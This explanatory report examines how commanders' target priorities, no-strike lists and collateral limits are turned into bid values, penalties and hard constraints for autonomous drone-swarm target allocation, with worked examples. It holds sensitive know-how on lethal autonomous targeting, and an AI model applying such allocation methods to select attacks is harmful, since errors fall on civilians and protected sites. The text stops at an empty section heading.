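# Rules of Engagement and Commander Priorities as Utility Functions in Drone Swarm Target Allocation

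## Drone swarms, target allocation and a commander's orders

A drone swarm is a group of drones that divide tasks among themselves by exchanging messages, without a central controller. When the drones carry weapons, one of those tasks is target allocation, the assignment of drones to targets. Researchers have studied the mathematics of allocation since the 1950s.

Commanders give orders in words, such as "the radar matters most", "keep away from the hospital" and "do not fire unless sure". Software cannot compute with sentences like these, so somebody has to turn them into encoded orders, which are values, penalties, thresholds and constraints, and load them into the drones before launch. Each translation loses part of the original order and may add something the commander never said. It also raises a question of responsibility: whether someone who chooses the numbers thereby decides on each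 particular attack that follows, meaning one use of force against one object at one time and place.

### Why a swarm carries its orders with it

A remotely piloted drone depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that American formations must now expect to be "jammed across the spectrum" (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*). Ukrainian units increasingly use drones that can finish a combat mission after Russian jamming has cut off the operator, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026).

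A commander who expects to lose the radio link can order the drones to turn back when that happens. If they are to continue, everything the commander would have sent by radio must already be stored on board. A single drone flying at a target its operator has picked may need little more than the target's position and appearance. A swarm needs far more, because the drones must allocate targets among themselves and reallocate them when a drone crashes or a new vehicle comes into view.

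Besides jamming, the number of vehicles per operator is a reason to hand this work to software. The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator program aims to let a single operator direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). One person in charge of many vehicles will leave much of the division of labour to the machines even when the radio works perfectly.

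One drone could in principle lead and plan for the rest. *Task Assignment for a Physical Agent Team*, a study of search-and-rescue drones by Ahmed, Patel and colleagues, gives the usual objections: the leader is a single point of failure, reacts slowly to change, and performs poorly when no drone can see the whole scene. According to *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*, by Whitten, Choi and colleagues, planning among the drones themselves helps most when they can communicate more easily with one another than with their base. A swarm under jamming may well be in that position, since a short link to a neighbour can survive noise that blocks a long link to base.

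Short-range radio links can fail as well. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *CC-OPI*, describe how a swarm that relies on them breaks up into "information islands", groups of drones that can communicate only among themselves. Two islands may then claim the same valuable task while another task goes to no one. In their simulations of rescue drones with a radio range of 250 metres, a method built for broken networks completed about 80 per cent of the tasks, roughly seven percentage points more than standard allocation rules that also replanned in flight and about 20 points more than standard methods that settled the whole plan before moving. Duplicated tasks waste a trip in a rescue, but with armed drones they put two warheads on an object when the plan called for one. The islands still share whatever orders their operators loaded before launch, so those orders are the main thing keeping the swarm's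 conduct consistent.

### The weapon-target assignment problem

Operations researchers know target allocation as the weapon-target assignment problem. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, trace it to work by Manne in 1958 and set it out as follows. Every target $j$ has a value $V_j$. A weapon $i$ has a probability $p_{ij}$ of destroying that target, so the target survives the weapon with probability $1 - p_{ij}$. A target under attack from several weapons survives only if all of them fail, and the formula therefore multiplies the survival probabilities together, on the assumption that the weapons succeed or fail independently. With each drone as one weapon, and $x_{ij}$ equal to 1 if drone $i$ attacks target $j$ and 0 if it does not, the task is to choose the $x_{ij}$ that

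$$\text{minimise} \quad \sum_j V_j \prod_i (1 - p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

while sending each drone to at most one target. In words: multiply the value of each target by the probability that it survives, add up the results, and pick the allocation with the smallest total.

Suppose there are two targets, worth 10 and 6, and two drones that each have an even chance of destroying whatever they attack. The best plan is the one that leaves the lowest expected value of surviving targets. If both drones attack the first target, it survives with probability 0.25, and the expected surviving value is 10 × 0.25 + 6 = 8.5. If both attack the second, it is 10 + 1.5 = 11.5. If they attack one target each, it is 5 + 3 = 8, which makes this the best plan. The first drone sent to the more valuable target removes 5 points of expected value, but a second would remove only 2.5, less than the 3 it could remove by attacking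 the other target.

The probabilities in this formula describe weapons and targets, and tests can in principle check them, whereas the values record how much somebody cares about each target. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (2026) notes that these values let a planner prioritise one target over another. In *Distributed Marginal Return*, Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026) add a cost for each weapon, so that a drone stays unused if the target it could attack is worth less than the attack would cost. Even then, no term represents bystanders or doubt about whether the sensors have identified the object correctly. The formula can be extended further, and Ahuja and colleagues mention practical versions that cap the number of weapons per target or even set a lower limit on a target's chance of survival.

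With 20 drones and 20 targets, there are 20²⁰ ways to give each drone a target, or about 10²⁶. Finding the best allocation is an NP-complete problem, so nobody knows a method that always solves it quickly as the numbers grow. Ahuja and colleagues solved cases with up to 80 weapons and 80 targets exactly, and found nearly optimal answers for 200 of each within seconds. They worked on the static version, in which the planner knows every target at the outset and all weapons strike in one stage. In the dynamic version, weapons strike in stages, and the planner uses the results of each stage to plan the next. A drone swarm faces the dynamic version, with less computing power than a headquarters and no drone that sees everything. In practice, it has to use a good but not necessarily optimal allocation that the drones can reach by exchanging information with their neighbours.

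### How a swarm divides the targets

An auction is a common way to reach such an answer. It needs a utility function, a formula that scores every possible allocation so that software can pick the highest. The formula above becomes a utility function if it counts the expected value that the drones destroy instead of the value that survives; the ranking of allocations stays the same. Ahmed and colleagues use a simple utility function for their rescue drones, the utility of each target served minus a penalty for flying there. A bid is the number that a drone announces for a task, usually the utility that doing the task would add. No money is involved, and all the drones compute with the same function on behalf of the team.

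The best-known auction of this kind is the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which Choi, Brunet and How (2009) introduced in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) still describes it as a cornerstone of the field. The algorithm alternates between two phases.

In the first phase, each drone works alone. It adds tasks one at a time to an ordered list called its bundle, each time choosing the task that would add most to its score given the tasks already there. It stops when the bundle is full or no remaining task is worth adding. This procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the best next step every time without looking further ahead. A drone may add a task only if its bid beats the highest bid it has heard of for that task. It also keeps a record of the winning bid for every task, the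 drone that made it, and the time of the information.

In the second phase, neighbouring drones exchange these records, and the time stamps help show whose information is newer. A drone that finds a higher bid for a task in its bundle drops that task and every task it added later, because its bids for the later tasks assumed it would also do the earlier one. For example, if a drone planned to fly to task A and then to B, it based its bid for B on leaving from A. The drone then returns to the first phase to refill its bundle.

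For example, two drones each have room for two tasks. Drone 1 bids 9 for task A and then 6 for B. Drone 2, which is closer to A, bids 10 for A and then 5 for C. After they exchange bids, drone 1 loses A and so drops B too. In the next round, it recalculates its bid for B from its own position and bids 7. It could add C for 4, but drone 2 has already bid 5. The next exchange changes nothing, so the auction ends with A and C assigned to drone 2 and B to drone 1, without either drone handling the whole calculation.

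Choi and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions about the scores, the procedure always ends in an allocation without conflicts. The main assumption is diminishing marginal gain, which means that adding tasks to a drone's bundle must never make another task worth more to it. Whitten and colleagues report that, if this holds, the allocation achieves at least half of the best possible score in theory and over 90 per cent in simulations. The drones only have to agree on who won each task, so they do not need identical pictures of the scene. They do need a connected network, a requirement that is not met when the swarm splits into Liu and Zhang's islands.

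It can make sense to send two drones at one target, but the basic auction gives each task a single winner. Whitten and colleagues suggest listing such a target as several copies of the same task. Mammadov and colleagues point out that if each drone works out its bid separately, the bids can add up to more than the drones would achieve together. Two drones that each have an even chance against a target worth 10 would each bid 5, but together they would remove only 7.5 on average. Their algorithm therefore accepts the highest bid, discards every other bid that involves the same weapon or target, and repeats this with the remaining bids. The drones then work out new bids for the next round. The researchers prove that the gains from the accepted bids add up exactly under this method. However, each drone must wait for the bids of all the others before a round can finish.

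The allocation algorithm works the same way whatever the scores represent. Whitten and colleagues explain that designers can account for objectives, each drone's performance, and many constraints through the scoring function. The function can also reflect fuel, flying time, and a commander's priorities. Once the drones lose their link to the commander, the functions and constraints on board are their only guide to those priorities. Whitten and colleagues had to extend the algorithm to handle orders that make one task depend on another.

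### Four kinds of order

The law of war applies to every attack, whatever a commander wants. It forbids attacks on civilians, attacks with no specific military target, and attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. It also requires attackers to take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target. Rules of engagement are orders from higher levels of command that state when, where, against whom and how force may be used. Former and serving military practitioners writing for Just Security, an online forum on law and security, describe them as narrower than the law because they also reflect policy and the needs of the operation. The rules may close an area to attacks, or allow them only at certain hours or with certain munitions, so a lawful attack can still break them. Following the rules does not guarantee that an attack is lawful, because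 the legal tests depend on the facts of each case.

Four kinds of orders matter most for a swarm. Some appear in the rules of engagement and others in separate lists or directives.

In a target priority list, a commander ranks target types by their importance to his or her objectives. Under a 2016 Pentagon manual, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, an object is a valid target only if its function for the enemy is relevant to the commander's objectives and the law of war allows the attack.

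A no-strike list identifies objects that must not be attacked, such as hospitals and schools. Several government agencies compile it, sometimes with allies, and tailor it to the operation. Just Security gives the example of a factory that might release dangerous chemicals if bombed. Units normally receive updates to the list in real time, but a swarm without a communications link will not.

A collateral limit is the greatest expected civilian harm that an order allows, for one strike or a whole mission. American planners estimate how many civilians a strike may kill or injure, and under the rules of engagement that estimate determines who may approve the strike. In Just Security's example, a strike expected to kill two civilians might need a one-star general's approval, while a lower-ranking team could otherwise have approved it.

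Engagement criteria define what forces must establish about an object before they may attack it. US forces use the term positive identification, which requires "reasonable certainty" that the object is a legitimate military target. When nobody has the target in view, the rules may require two kinds of evidence, such as an intercepted phone call and earlier intelligence.

These practices developed mostly in counter-insurgency campaigns, and the Just Security writers warn that many of them would be unworkable against an enemy of comparable strength. Such an enemy is also the most able to jam a swarm. Several of the practices assume that a person can be reached, but a drone that has lost its link cannot refer a doubtful strike to a general, so whoever encodes the order has to substitute something else for the general's decision.

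The two basic ways to encode a prohibition or limit are hard constraints and penalties. A hard constraint removes an option whatever its utility. A penalty is subtracted from the option's utility, so a large enough gain can outweigh it. If an attack would add 10 points, a penalty of 8 leaves it with 2, and the software may still choose it. A penalty of 12 would give that attack a negative score, but an attack worth 13 would still score 1. Priorities usually become values, which determine bids. No-strike lists become hard constraints, collateral limits become thresholds or penalties, and engagement criteria become confidence thresholds and conditions.

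### The running example

Four identical drones lose contact with their commander but can still message one another. Each can attack once, with a 0.6 chance of destroying its target, independently of the others. The area below them contains a radar, a missile launcher, a supply truck and a clinic. The clinic is on the no-strike list. The commander ranked the radar first on the priority list, the launcher second and the truck third, but did not say how much more each matters than the next.

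## Target priority lists as bid values

A drone needs a number for each target before it can bid, but a commander's list such as "radar first, launcher second, truck third" gives only a ranking. *Cooperative Control Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (Volle, 2018) recounts an old classification by the analyst Samuel Matlin that separates allocation problems in which planners know only how the targets rank from those in which they have values on a single scale. Somebody has to turn the commander's ranking into values, and any three numbers in descending order would fit the list.

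### One ranking, three allocations

If a target is worth $V$ and $n$ drones are already on their way to it, the next drone adds

$$V \times 0.6 \times 0.4^{n}$$

to the expected value destroyed. The factor $0.4^{n}$ is the chance that all the earlier drones fail, since only then does the extra one matter. For a radar worth 10, the first drone adds 6, the second 2.4 and the third 0.96. These amounts are the marginal gains. With identical drones, the best allocation simply takes the largest gains available, one drone at a time, as Volle argues for weapons of equal effectiveness.

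Suppose a staff officer enters 10 for the radar, 9 for the launcher and 1 for the truck. The first and second drones sent to the launcher then add 5.4 and 2.16, and the first sent to the truck adds 0.6. The four largest gains are 6, 5.4, 2.4 and 2.16, so two drones go to the radar and two to the launcher. If the officer enters 3 for the launcher instead, its gains drop to 1.8 and 0.72, and a third drone at the radar adds more than a second at the launcher. If the officer enters 10, 9 and 8, the first drone sent to the truck adds 4.8, which is more than a second drone would add at any target.

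| Values (radar, launcher, truck) | Drones sent | Chance of destroying each |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 1 | 2, 2, 0 | 84%, 84%, 0% |
| 10, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 0 | 94%, 60%, 0% |
| 10, 9, 8 | 2, 1, 1 | 84%, 60%, 60% |

All three rows follow the commander's ranking, but only the values 10, 9 and 8 put the truck and its driver under attack. With the radar at 10 and the launcher at 9, the threshold for attacking the truck is 3.6, where a first drone at the truck adds as much as a second drone at the launcher. Raising the truck's value from 3.5 to 3.7 therefore puts the driver under attack, but the truck ranks third at both values, so an officer can't use the ranking to choose between them.

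The turning point also depends on the weapon. If each drone had a 0.8 chance of destroying its target, a second attack on the launcher would add less expected value, and the allocation would send a drone to the truck if the truck's value were above 1.8. Drones with the stronger warhead would attack a truck valued at 3, while drones with the weaker one would not. Fitting better warheads can therefore change which targets are attacked even when the priorities stay the same.

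Multiplying all three values by ten doesn't change the allocation, because every gain grows in the same proportion, but adding the same amount to each can change it. If the officer adds 7 to 10, 9 and 1, the values become 17, 16 and 8, and one drone moves from the launcher to the truck. The ratios between the values therefore have to reflect how much the targets are worth relative to each other. Setting a radar at 10 and a launcher at 5 implies that destroying one radar is worth as much as destroying two launchers, but a commander who wrote "radar first" did not say that.

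The same values can produce a different allocation if the swarm splits into isolated groups. Suppose the four drones split into two pairs. With values of 10, 9 and 8, each pair sends one drone to the radar and one to the launcher, and no drone attacks the truck. With values of 10, 3 and 1, each pair sends both drones to the radar, and no drone attacks the launcher.

### Distance, risk and time

A designer who wanted a bid to reflect the drone and its flight as well as the target's value could write

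$$\text{bid} = V \cdot p \cdot s \cdot r \cdot d^{\,t} - c$$

Here $p$ is the drone's chance of destroying the target once it arrives, $s$ is the chance that the target survives the drones already sent, and $r$ is the chance that the drone reaches the target. The factor $d$ reduces the value for each of the $t$ minutes of flight, and $c$ is a penalty for the trip and the drone. A further penalty can account for civilian harm.

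Designers discount for time because a mobile target may drive away and because early results are often worth more. Discounting can reverse a commander's ranking. If a bid depends only on value and time, and value falls by 5 per cent a minute, a radar worth 10 that is 20 minutes away scores 10 × 0.95²⁰, or 3.58. A launcher worth 5 that is 3 minutes away scores higher, at 5 × 0.95³, or 4.29. At 3 per cent a minute, the radar scores higher, by 5.44 to 4.56, and the order changes at about 4 per cent. The drone could therefore choose the launcher even though the commander ranked the radar first and gave it twice the value, because of a rate that an engineer may have regarded as a technical setting.

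Risk on the way works similarly. In Volle's model, a weapon faces a fixed chance of being lost per unit of distance, so its chance of arriving shrinks the farther it has to travel. At a 5 per cent risk per kilometre, a drone 10 kilometres from the radar has a 60 per cent chance of reaching it, and its expected gain falls from 6 to about 3.6. If a launcher worth 9 is 2 kilometres away, the expected gain there is about 4.9. The enemy can therefore influence the swarm's priorities by placing air defences along the route to the most important targets. Avoiding a well-defended radar may be sensible, but some commanders rank a radar first knowing that many drones will be lost on the way.

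When a bid contains only products, only the ratios between the values matter. Once the software subtracts a cost for each drone, the size of the values matters too, so whoever sets the scale decides how much military value justifies using a drone. With values of 10, 3 and 1 and a cost of 1 per drone, the fourth drone stays unused because its gain at the radar is only 0.96. If the officer had written the same priorities as 100, 30 and 10, the gain would be 9.6 and the drone would attack.

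In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) of the German Aerospace Center describe a conventional method for assigning interceptors to incoming missiles. The cost of sending an interceptor to a target is a weighted sum of the target's distance, relative speed, priority, and relevance to the mission, such as how close it is to a defended site. They call these weights "brittle and scenario-dependent". Because the software minimizes total cost and all the weights are positive, a more important target must have a lower priority number. An operator who entered a high number for a high-priority target would steer interceptors away from it.

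### Diminishing marginal gain and the guarantee of half

The bundle algorithm's performance guarantee requires diminishing marginal gain, meaning that no task on a drone's list can make another worth more. This condition always holds in the running example because each drone attacks only once. Mammadov and colleagues note that the bundle algorithm then reduces to a simpler auction for single tasks.

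Even a simple travel penalty can make the values for a drone with several munitions violate the condition. Suppose a launcher is worth 10 and the flight there carries a penalty of 8, for a net value of 2. If the drone is already going to a radar next door, the extra flight adds a penalty of only 1, so the launcher's net value rises to 9. Time discounting does not cause this violation, because an extra stop can delay a drone's arrival but cannot speed it up.

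A related problem arises between drones when one hit achieves nothing. In the rescue scenario of Ahmed and colleagues, a target yields its full utility only once the required number of drones has arrived, and nothing before that. In their example, there are three drones and two targets, one of which needs three drones and the other two. An ordinary auction sends two drones to the larger job and one to the smaller, so neither gets done. They solve this by dividing the target's utility by the number of drones still missing, which makes the target more attractive as the group fills up. A bunker that takes two warheads to destroy would need the same treatment. If the software gave it an ordinary value, a single drone might attack it alone and fail to destroy it.

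Even where the condition holds, an auction's total score can be close to its guaranteed minimum, which is half the best possible score. Suppose each target may have only one attacker. Drone 1 could gain 10 at the radar or 9.9 at the launcher, while drone 2 could gain 9.9 at the radar but cannot reach the launcher. The auction assigns drone 1 to the radar because 10 is the highest bid, which leaves drone 2 without a target. The total is 10, but sending drone 1 to the launcher and drone 2 to the radar would have scored 19.8. The total cannot fall below half the best possible score because each winning bid blocks at most two assignments in the best plan, one that needs the same drone and one that needs the same target. Neither can be worth more than the winning bid, or the auction would have accepted it first.

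The guarantee of at least half the best total score protects the commander's first priority only when the target values are far enough apart. With values of 10, 9 and 8, the best allocation scores 18.6. A plan that sends two drones to the launcher, two to the truck and none to the radar, the first priority, scores 14.28, or 77 per cent of the best. Four identical drones in good contact would not choose that plan, but the guarantee does not rule it out. With values of 10, 3 and 1, a plan that leaves out the radar can reach only about 31 per cent of the best score, so the guarantee does rule it out.

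### Strict ordering and required probabilities

Some commanders intend a ranking to be strict, so that no number of lower-ranked targets makes up for a higher-ranked one. Under strict ordering, all four drones go to the radar, because the fourth still raises the chance of destroying it from 94 to 97 per cent. The same drone would have had a 60 per cent chance of destroying a launcher that no other drone had attacked.

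Bid values can reproduce a strict priority order if the gaps between them are wide enough. With four drones, the radar must be worth more than 15.6 times as much as the launcher. Each additional drone multiplies the required ratio by 2.5, so with 20 drones it is about 36 million. This ratio follows directly from the rule "always the radar first", but few commanders would endorse it if they were told the number.

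Strict ordering becomes more reasonable when there is a limit on how much attention each target receives. Volle observes that military planners typically specify a desired probability of destruction for each target rather than a value in arbitrary units. His drones stop adding weapons to a target once its probability of destruction reaches that level. In the version he calls enforced tiering, the drones ignore lower-tier targets until every target in the higher tiers has reached its required probability.

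The software does this by adding a fixed penalty for every tier that still has to wait. The penalty must be larger than any cost the waiting tier could produce once it opens. Otherwise, finishing the last target in the higher tier would raise the total cost, and the drones might never finish it, even if it is the commander's first priority, to keep the lower tier closed.

Volle also gives a case in which strict tiers leave a requirement unmet unnecessarily. A first-tier target requires a 90 per cent chance of destruction and a second-tier target requires 50 per cent. Three weapons are available, with success chances of 89, 50 and 10 per cent. Assigning the best weapon to the first-tier target leaves it one percentage point short. The tier rule therefore sends the 50 per cent weapon there as well, leaving only the 10 per cent weapon for the second-tier target. Without tiers, the 50 per cent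 weapon goes to the second-tier target and the 10 per cent weapon makes up the shortfall on the first, so both requirements are met.

Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, writes the required probability as a hard constraint, on the ground that "some targets must be hit with almost certainty". If $\varepsilon$ is the greatest acceptable chance that the target survives, the number of drones $n$ must satisfy

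$$(1-p)^{n} \le \varepsilon$$

If the commander in the running example requires 90 per cent for the radar, 80 per cent for the launcher and 60 per cent for the truck, the radar needs three drones, the launcher two and the truck one. The total is six drones, but the swarm has only four. Software that treats all three requirements as hard constraints will find no permitted allocation, so someone must decide before launch what happens in a shortage.

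Volle concentrates on shortages, and his rules lead to quite different attacks. One rule gives each target a penalty equal to its shortfall from the required probability, divided by $(1-\text{required probability})^{\omega}$, where the operator can tune the exponent $\omega$. When $\omega$ is 1, the shortfalls for the radar, launcher and truck count 10, 5 and 2.5 times respectively. When it is 2.5, they count about 316, 56 and 10 times. The rule thus turns the required probabilities back into values, and the exponent controls how far apart those values are. Another rule is meant to complete as many targets as possible regardless of rank, so each drone picks the target that needs the fewest additional weapons.

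| Rule for four drones, with requirements of 90%, 80% and 60% | Radar | Launcher | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted shortfall, exponent 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted shortfall, exponent 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Strict tiers | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| As many completed targets as possible | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The rule that completes the most targets gives the radar only one drone, although the commander ranked the radar first and demanded the greatest certainty for it. The rule may suit someone who sees no value in partly completed targets, but it fits this commander's priorities poorly.

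Required probabilities are, however, easier for a commander to understand than values. "Be 90 per cent sure of the radar" has a plain meaning, and weapon tests can show whether three drones are enough. The difficulty returns only when there are too few drones to meet every requirement, which is probably normal for a swarm that has been losing drones.

Leaving out the values treats all the targets as equally important, which contradicts the priority list. Norkin offers a formula for cases in which relative values are hard to estimate, where the software maximises the probability of hitting every target. In the running example, this probability is zero if any target has no attacker, so the truck always gets a drone. Sending the fourth drone to the truck also raises that probability exactly as much as sending it to the radar.

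### Asking people for the numbers

US Army staffs use target value analysis to draw up priority lists. They first identify what the enemy commander needs to succeed, which gives them a list of high-value targets. They then rank the targets whose loss would most help their own plan as high-payoff targets. Staffs usually add guidance on when to attack each type and what effect to aim for. The ranking normally gives only an order of importance, so staffs cannot tell from it how many trucks are worth a radar.

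Decision analysts use swing weighting to answer that kind of question. The analyst asks the commander to imagine that all three targets are intact and only one can be destroyed. The commander picks the radar, and the analyst gives its destruction 100 points. The analyst then asks how many points destroying the launcher instead would be worth, and then the truck. Answers of 60 and 10 would give bid values of 10, 6 and 1. Because every question is about the change from intact to destroyed, the scale has a natural zero and the ratios between its values are meaningful. Asking "How important is the radar, from 1 to 10?" provides no such zero, and people may well give the three targets scores like 10, 9 and 8 just to show their order.

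An analyst can also ask the commander to choose between allocations instead of naming target values. Suppose two drones are going to the radar and one to the launcher, and a fourth could either join the attack on the launcher or go to the truck. Because each drone has a 0.6 chance of success, choosing the truck implies that it is worth more than 40 per cent of the launcher. Each such answer rules out some sets of target values.

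Another method, the analytic hierarchy process, derives weights by comparing two items at a time. *A method of Risk Analysis and threat management using analytic hierarchy process* (2026) applies it to air defence with six criteria: range, speed, altitude, lethality, intent and angle of attack. Six criteria make 15 pairs, so the decision-maker gives 15 judgements, which may be inconsistent. Someone who judges lethality twice as important as speed, and speed three times as important as altitude, ought to judge lethality six times as important as altitude. If they answer nine instead, the method can measure the inconsistency and produce weights that are a compromise between the judgements.

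In this procedure, a person weighs characteristics and never ranks the aircraft themselves, so the software can score an object that nobody foresaw. This is useful when a swarm meets a new kind of vehicle after losing its link. For the same reason, the commander gives up control over where any particular vehicle ranks.

All of these methods suffer from errors that decision analysts know well. People tend to spread weights too evenly, which in the running example would push the values towards 10, 9 and 8 and send a drone to the truck. They also give a target more total weight when the list splits it into parts, so a launcher listed as "launcher" and "launcher's command vehicle" may attract more drones than it would as one entry. Finally, they pay too little attention to how much is at stake. An officer may call the radar ten times as important as the truck whether the attack would silence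 it for an hour or a month, although the two results deserve very different values. Swing weighting reduces this last error by specifying the change in the question, but does not eliminate it.

Giving each target a single value also assumes that its value doesn't depend on what happens to the other targets. Matlin's classification, as Volle reports it, has a separate category for targets that matter because of another target. An anti-aircraft battery, for example, may be valuable only while it protects something important. Similarly, if the commander ranked the radar first because it guides the launcher, the radar's value should fall once the launcher is gone, but a swarm with fixed values would keep attacking it.

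### Where published research gets its values

Most research on weapon-target assignment takes the target values as given. Mammadov and colleagues, funded by the Australian defence science agency, describe a target's weight as its strategic importance but generated the weights at random for their simulations. This is a reasonable way to test whether an algorithm works for many different inputs, but it doesn't test whether the resulting allocations match anyone's intentions. In their design, target identities and values are the only information that all the drones share from the start, so a mistaken value would mislead every drone in the same way. They intend to add sensor networks that adjust priorities during the mission, which would change the values after the commander had approved them.

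*On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* places allocation third in a cycle of four tasks, after threat assessment and target selection. In air defence, software may do much of the threat assessment by classifying an approaching object and inferring its intent from its path, history and distance from the defended area. The defenders then typically select whatever poses the greatest threat. They can judge much about the danger from measurements such as an incoming missile's speed and course. The importance of a parked supply truck can't be measured in a comparable way, because it depends on the attacker's plan.

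Target values can also be chosen for computational convenience. *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Shin, Lee and Choi, 2019) gives every target the value $e^2$, about 7.39, and sets the success probability so that each hit lowers the logarithm of the target's remaining value by 1. This lets the software work with whole numbers. The paper studies how to keep interceptors from interfering with one another, and equal values did no harm there. If a fielded weapon kept those values, it would give a truck the same priority as a radar.

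Autenrieb and Ostermann try to avoid preset weights by having a large language model assign interceptors to targets. The model receives the positions and speeds of both, along with the priorities of the defended sites. They report more consistent assignments and better attention to mission priorities in simulation. Their design relies on a central coordinator with complete information, and a swarm under jamming does not have such a coordinator. Someone must still set the sites' priorities. A commander could read the weights in a formula before launch, but here the trade-off between priority and distance depends on the model's training and the wording of the prompt.

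## No-strike lists as hard constraints

A hard constraint is the obvious way to encode a no-strike list, but it can only be as good as the list, which comes from a long administrative process that can go wrong at several points.

### How an object gets onto the list

*No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2015) describes the American version of that process. Whoever nominates an object gives its name, its coordinates and their accuracy, the outline of its perimeter and, if known, how many people work there and when. Each object also gets a code for its function, such as 43420 for a medical clinic. Staff can produce a first draft of the list by searching the military's main target database, MIDB, for the codes that mark protected objects.

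The Defense Intelligence Agency supervises no-strike records and checks them for errors such as wrong coordinates, two numbers for the same object or a wrong function code. The commander responsible for the region approves the list and must send it to every level of command. Most units read it in the database, and those without access get it by e-mail, web page or message. A command may add an unverified object immediately if the object is at risk. Staff must check the target against the latest list before any attack.

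An object can lose its protection, for example if the enemy stores weapons in a school. Only the regional commander or a designated representative may take it off the list, and staff must record the time and the reason. The instruction allows troops to skip this step if they are taking fire from the object, or if intelligence confirms its military use and the attack cannot wait. For a hospital, the Geneva Conventions also require a warning. A plain hard constraint leaves out the procedure and its exceptions, so the swarm would not attack the clinic even if enemy soldiers were firing from its roof. This is stricter than the original order.

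A restricted target is a legitimate military target that forces may attack only under stated conditions. Just Security's examples are a bridge that friendly troops will need later and targets that may be attacked only at night, when fewer civilians are nearby. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require a separate list of restricted targets that states each restriction, the reason for it and who may approve an attack. Software can encode a restriction as a constraint that applies only while its condition is unmet. If the condition is a senior officer's approval, a drone that has lost its link cannot obtain it and has to treat the target as off limits. The most dangerous way to confuse the two lists is to put a no-strike site on the restricted list, because a clinic entered as "night attacks only" becomes a possible target after dark.

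### Deletion, closed zones and penalties

Suppose the launcher in the running example drives into the clinic's yard. The values are 10 for the radar, 9 for the launcher and 1 for the truck.

The software could delete the clinic from the tasks drones can bid on. No drone could then choose the clinic, whatever the values, but drones could still bid on the launcher, which is a separate task. Deletion also depends on the software matching what a drone sees to the entry on the list. If a drone reports the building as a command post, the report may create a new task that the deletion doesn't cover.

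A closed zone works by position instead. The software draws a boundary around the clinic and rejects every attack aimed inside it, whatever the target. This protects the launcher and the supposed command post as well as the clinic, so the enemy can use the zone to shelter vehicles. The drone has to repeat the test just before it strikes, because the launcher may have moved into a zone since the auction.

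The remaining option is a penalty of, say, 40 points for each attack aimed inside the boundary. That looks large enough to rule out such attacks, since all three targets together are worth only 20 points.

| Encoding, with the launcher in the clinic's yard | Drones sent to radar, launcher, truck at values 10, 9, 1 | The same at values 100, 90, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic deleted as an option | 2, 2, 0 | 2, 2, 0 |
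| Closed zone | 3, 0, 1 | 3, 0, 1 |
| Penalty of 40 per attack | 3, 0, 1 | 3, 1, 0 |

An officer might multiply the values by ten for an unrelated reason, such as stopping a fixed cost per drone from leaving drones unused. This changes neither the commander's ranking nor the penalty, but the first drone sent to the launcher now gains 54, or 14 after the penalty. That is more than the 9.6 from a third drone at the radar or the 6 from one at the truck, so the swarm attacks the launcher in the clinic's yard.

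Some software might apply the penalty once for the whole yard rather than once per attack. A second drone at the launcher would then add its full 21.6, because the first drone's attack has already triggered the penalty, and two drones would attack. This also breaks the condition of diminishing marginal gain, on which the auction's guarantee depends.

Gains that are each smaller than a penalty can add up to more than the penalty. At the original values, a drone can gain at most 6 by attacking one target, so an officer might set the penalty at 10. If the radar also moves into the yard, close enough to the launcher for one warhead to destroy both, the expected gain is 0.6 × 19, or 11.4. After the penalty, the attack still scores 1.4, more than the 0.6 available at the truck.

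A penalty larger than the value of all the targets combined would prevent these attacks, but that total changes whenever the swarm finds a new vehicle or somebody edits the values. Designers may still prefer penalties because the software can then compare every plan and always return an answer. But if the software has to give every drone a target and only forbidden targets are left, a penalty makes it choose the violation that scores best, whereas a hard constraint leaves it with no permitted attack. The designer must therefore make "do not attack" a valid result.

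In this example, closing the zone frees a drone that would have attacked the launcher, and that drone goes to the truck instead. Protecting the people in the clinic thus puts the truck's driver under attack, although the commander's order about the clinic did not concern the truck.

### An entry is not a building

All three encodings protect only what is on the no-strike list. They protect the clinic only if someone has listed it with the correct coordinates and it has not moved since.

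A clinic can be missing from a no-strike list because analysts have not reached it yet. If commanders have neither a target list nor designated areas to narrow the search, the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction tells analysts to work through towns in order of size, starting with the national capital, so the smallest come last. Coordinates taken from imagery with a resolution of 5 or 10 metres are not accurate enough for automated estimates of collateral damage, according to the instruction. A single point in the middle of a hospital also does not show that it has a wing 80 metres away, so the instruction encourages analysts to supply an outline.

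A no-strike list can also become outdated when a protected site moves. In 1999, US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The embassy had moved to a new building in 1996, but American databases still had it at its old address. A constraint built from that entry would have protected the wrong building. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that database maintenance had "suffered in recent years as our workforce has been spread thin".

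A no-strike list can also contain outdated entries. If the clinic closes and its entry remains, the swarm spares an empty building and loses, at most, a military opportunity. Omitting a protected site is a much worse error, so adding an entry should be easy and removing one hard, as in the American procedure.

### How wide the closed zone must be

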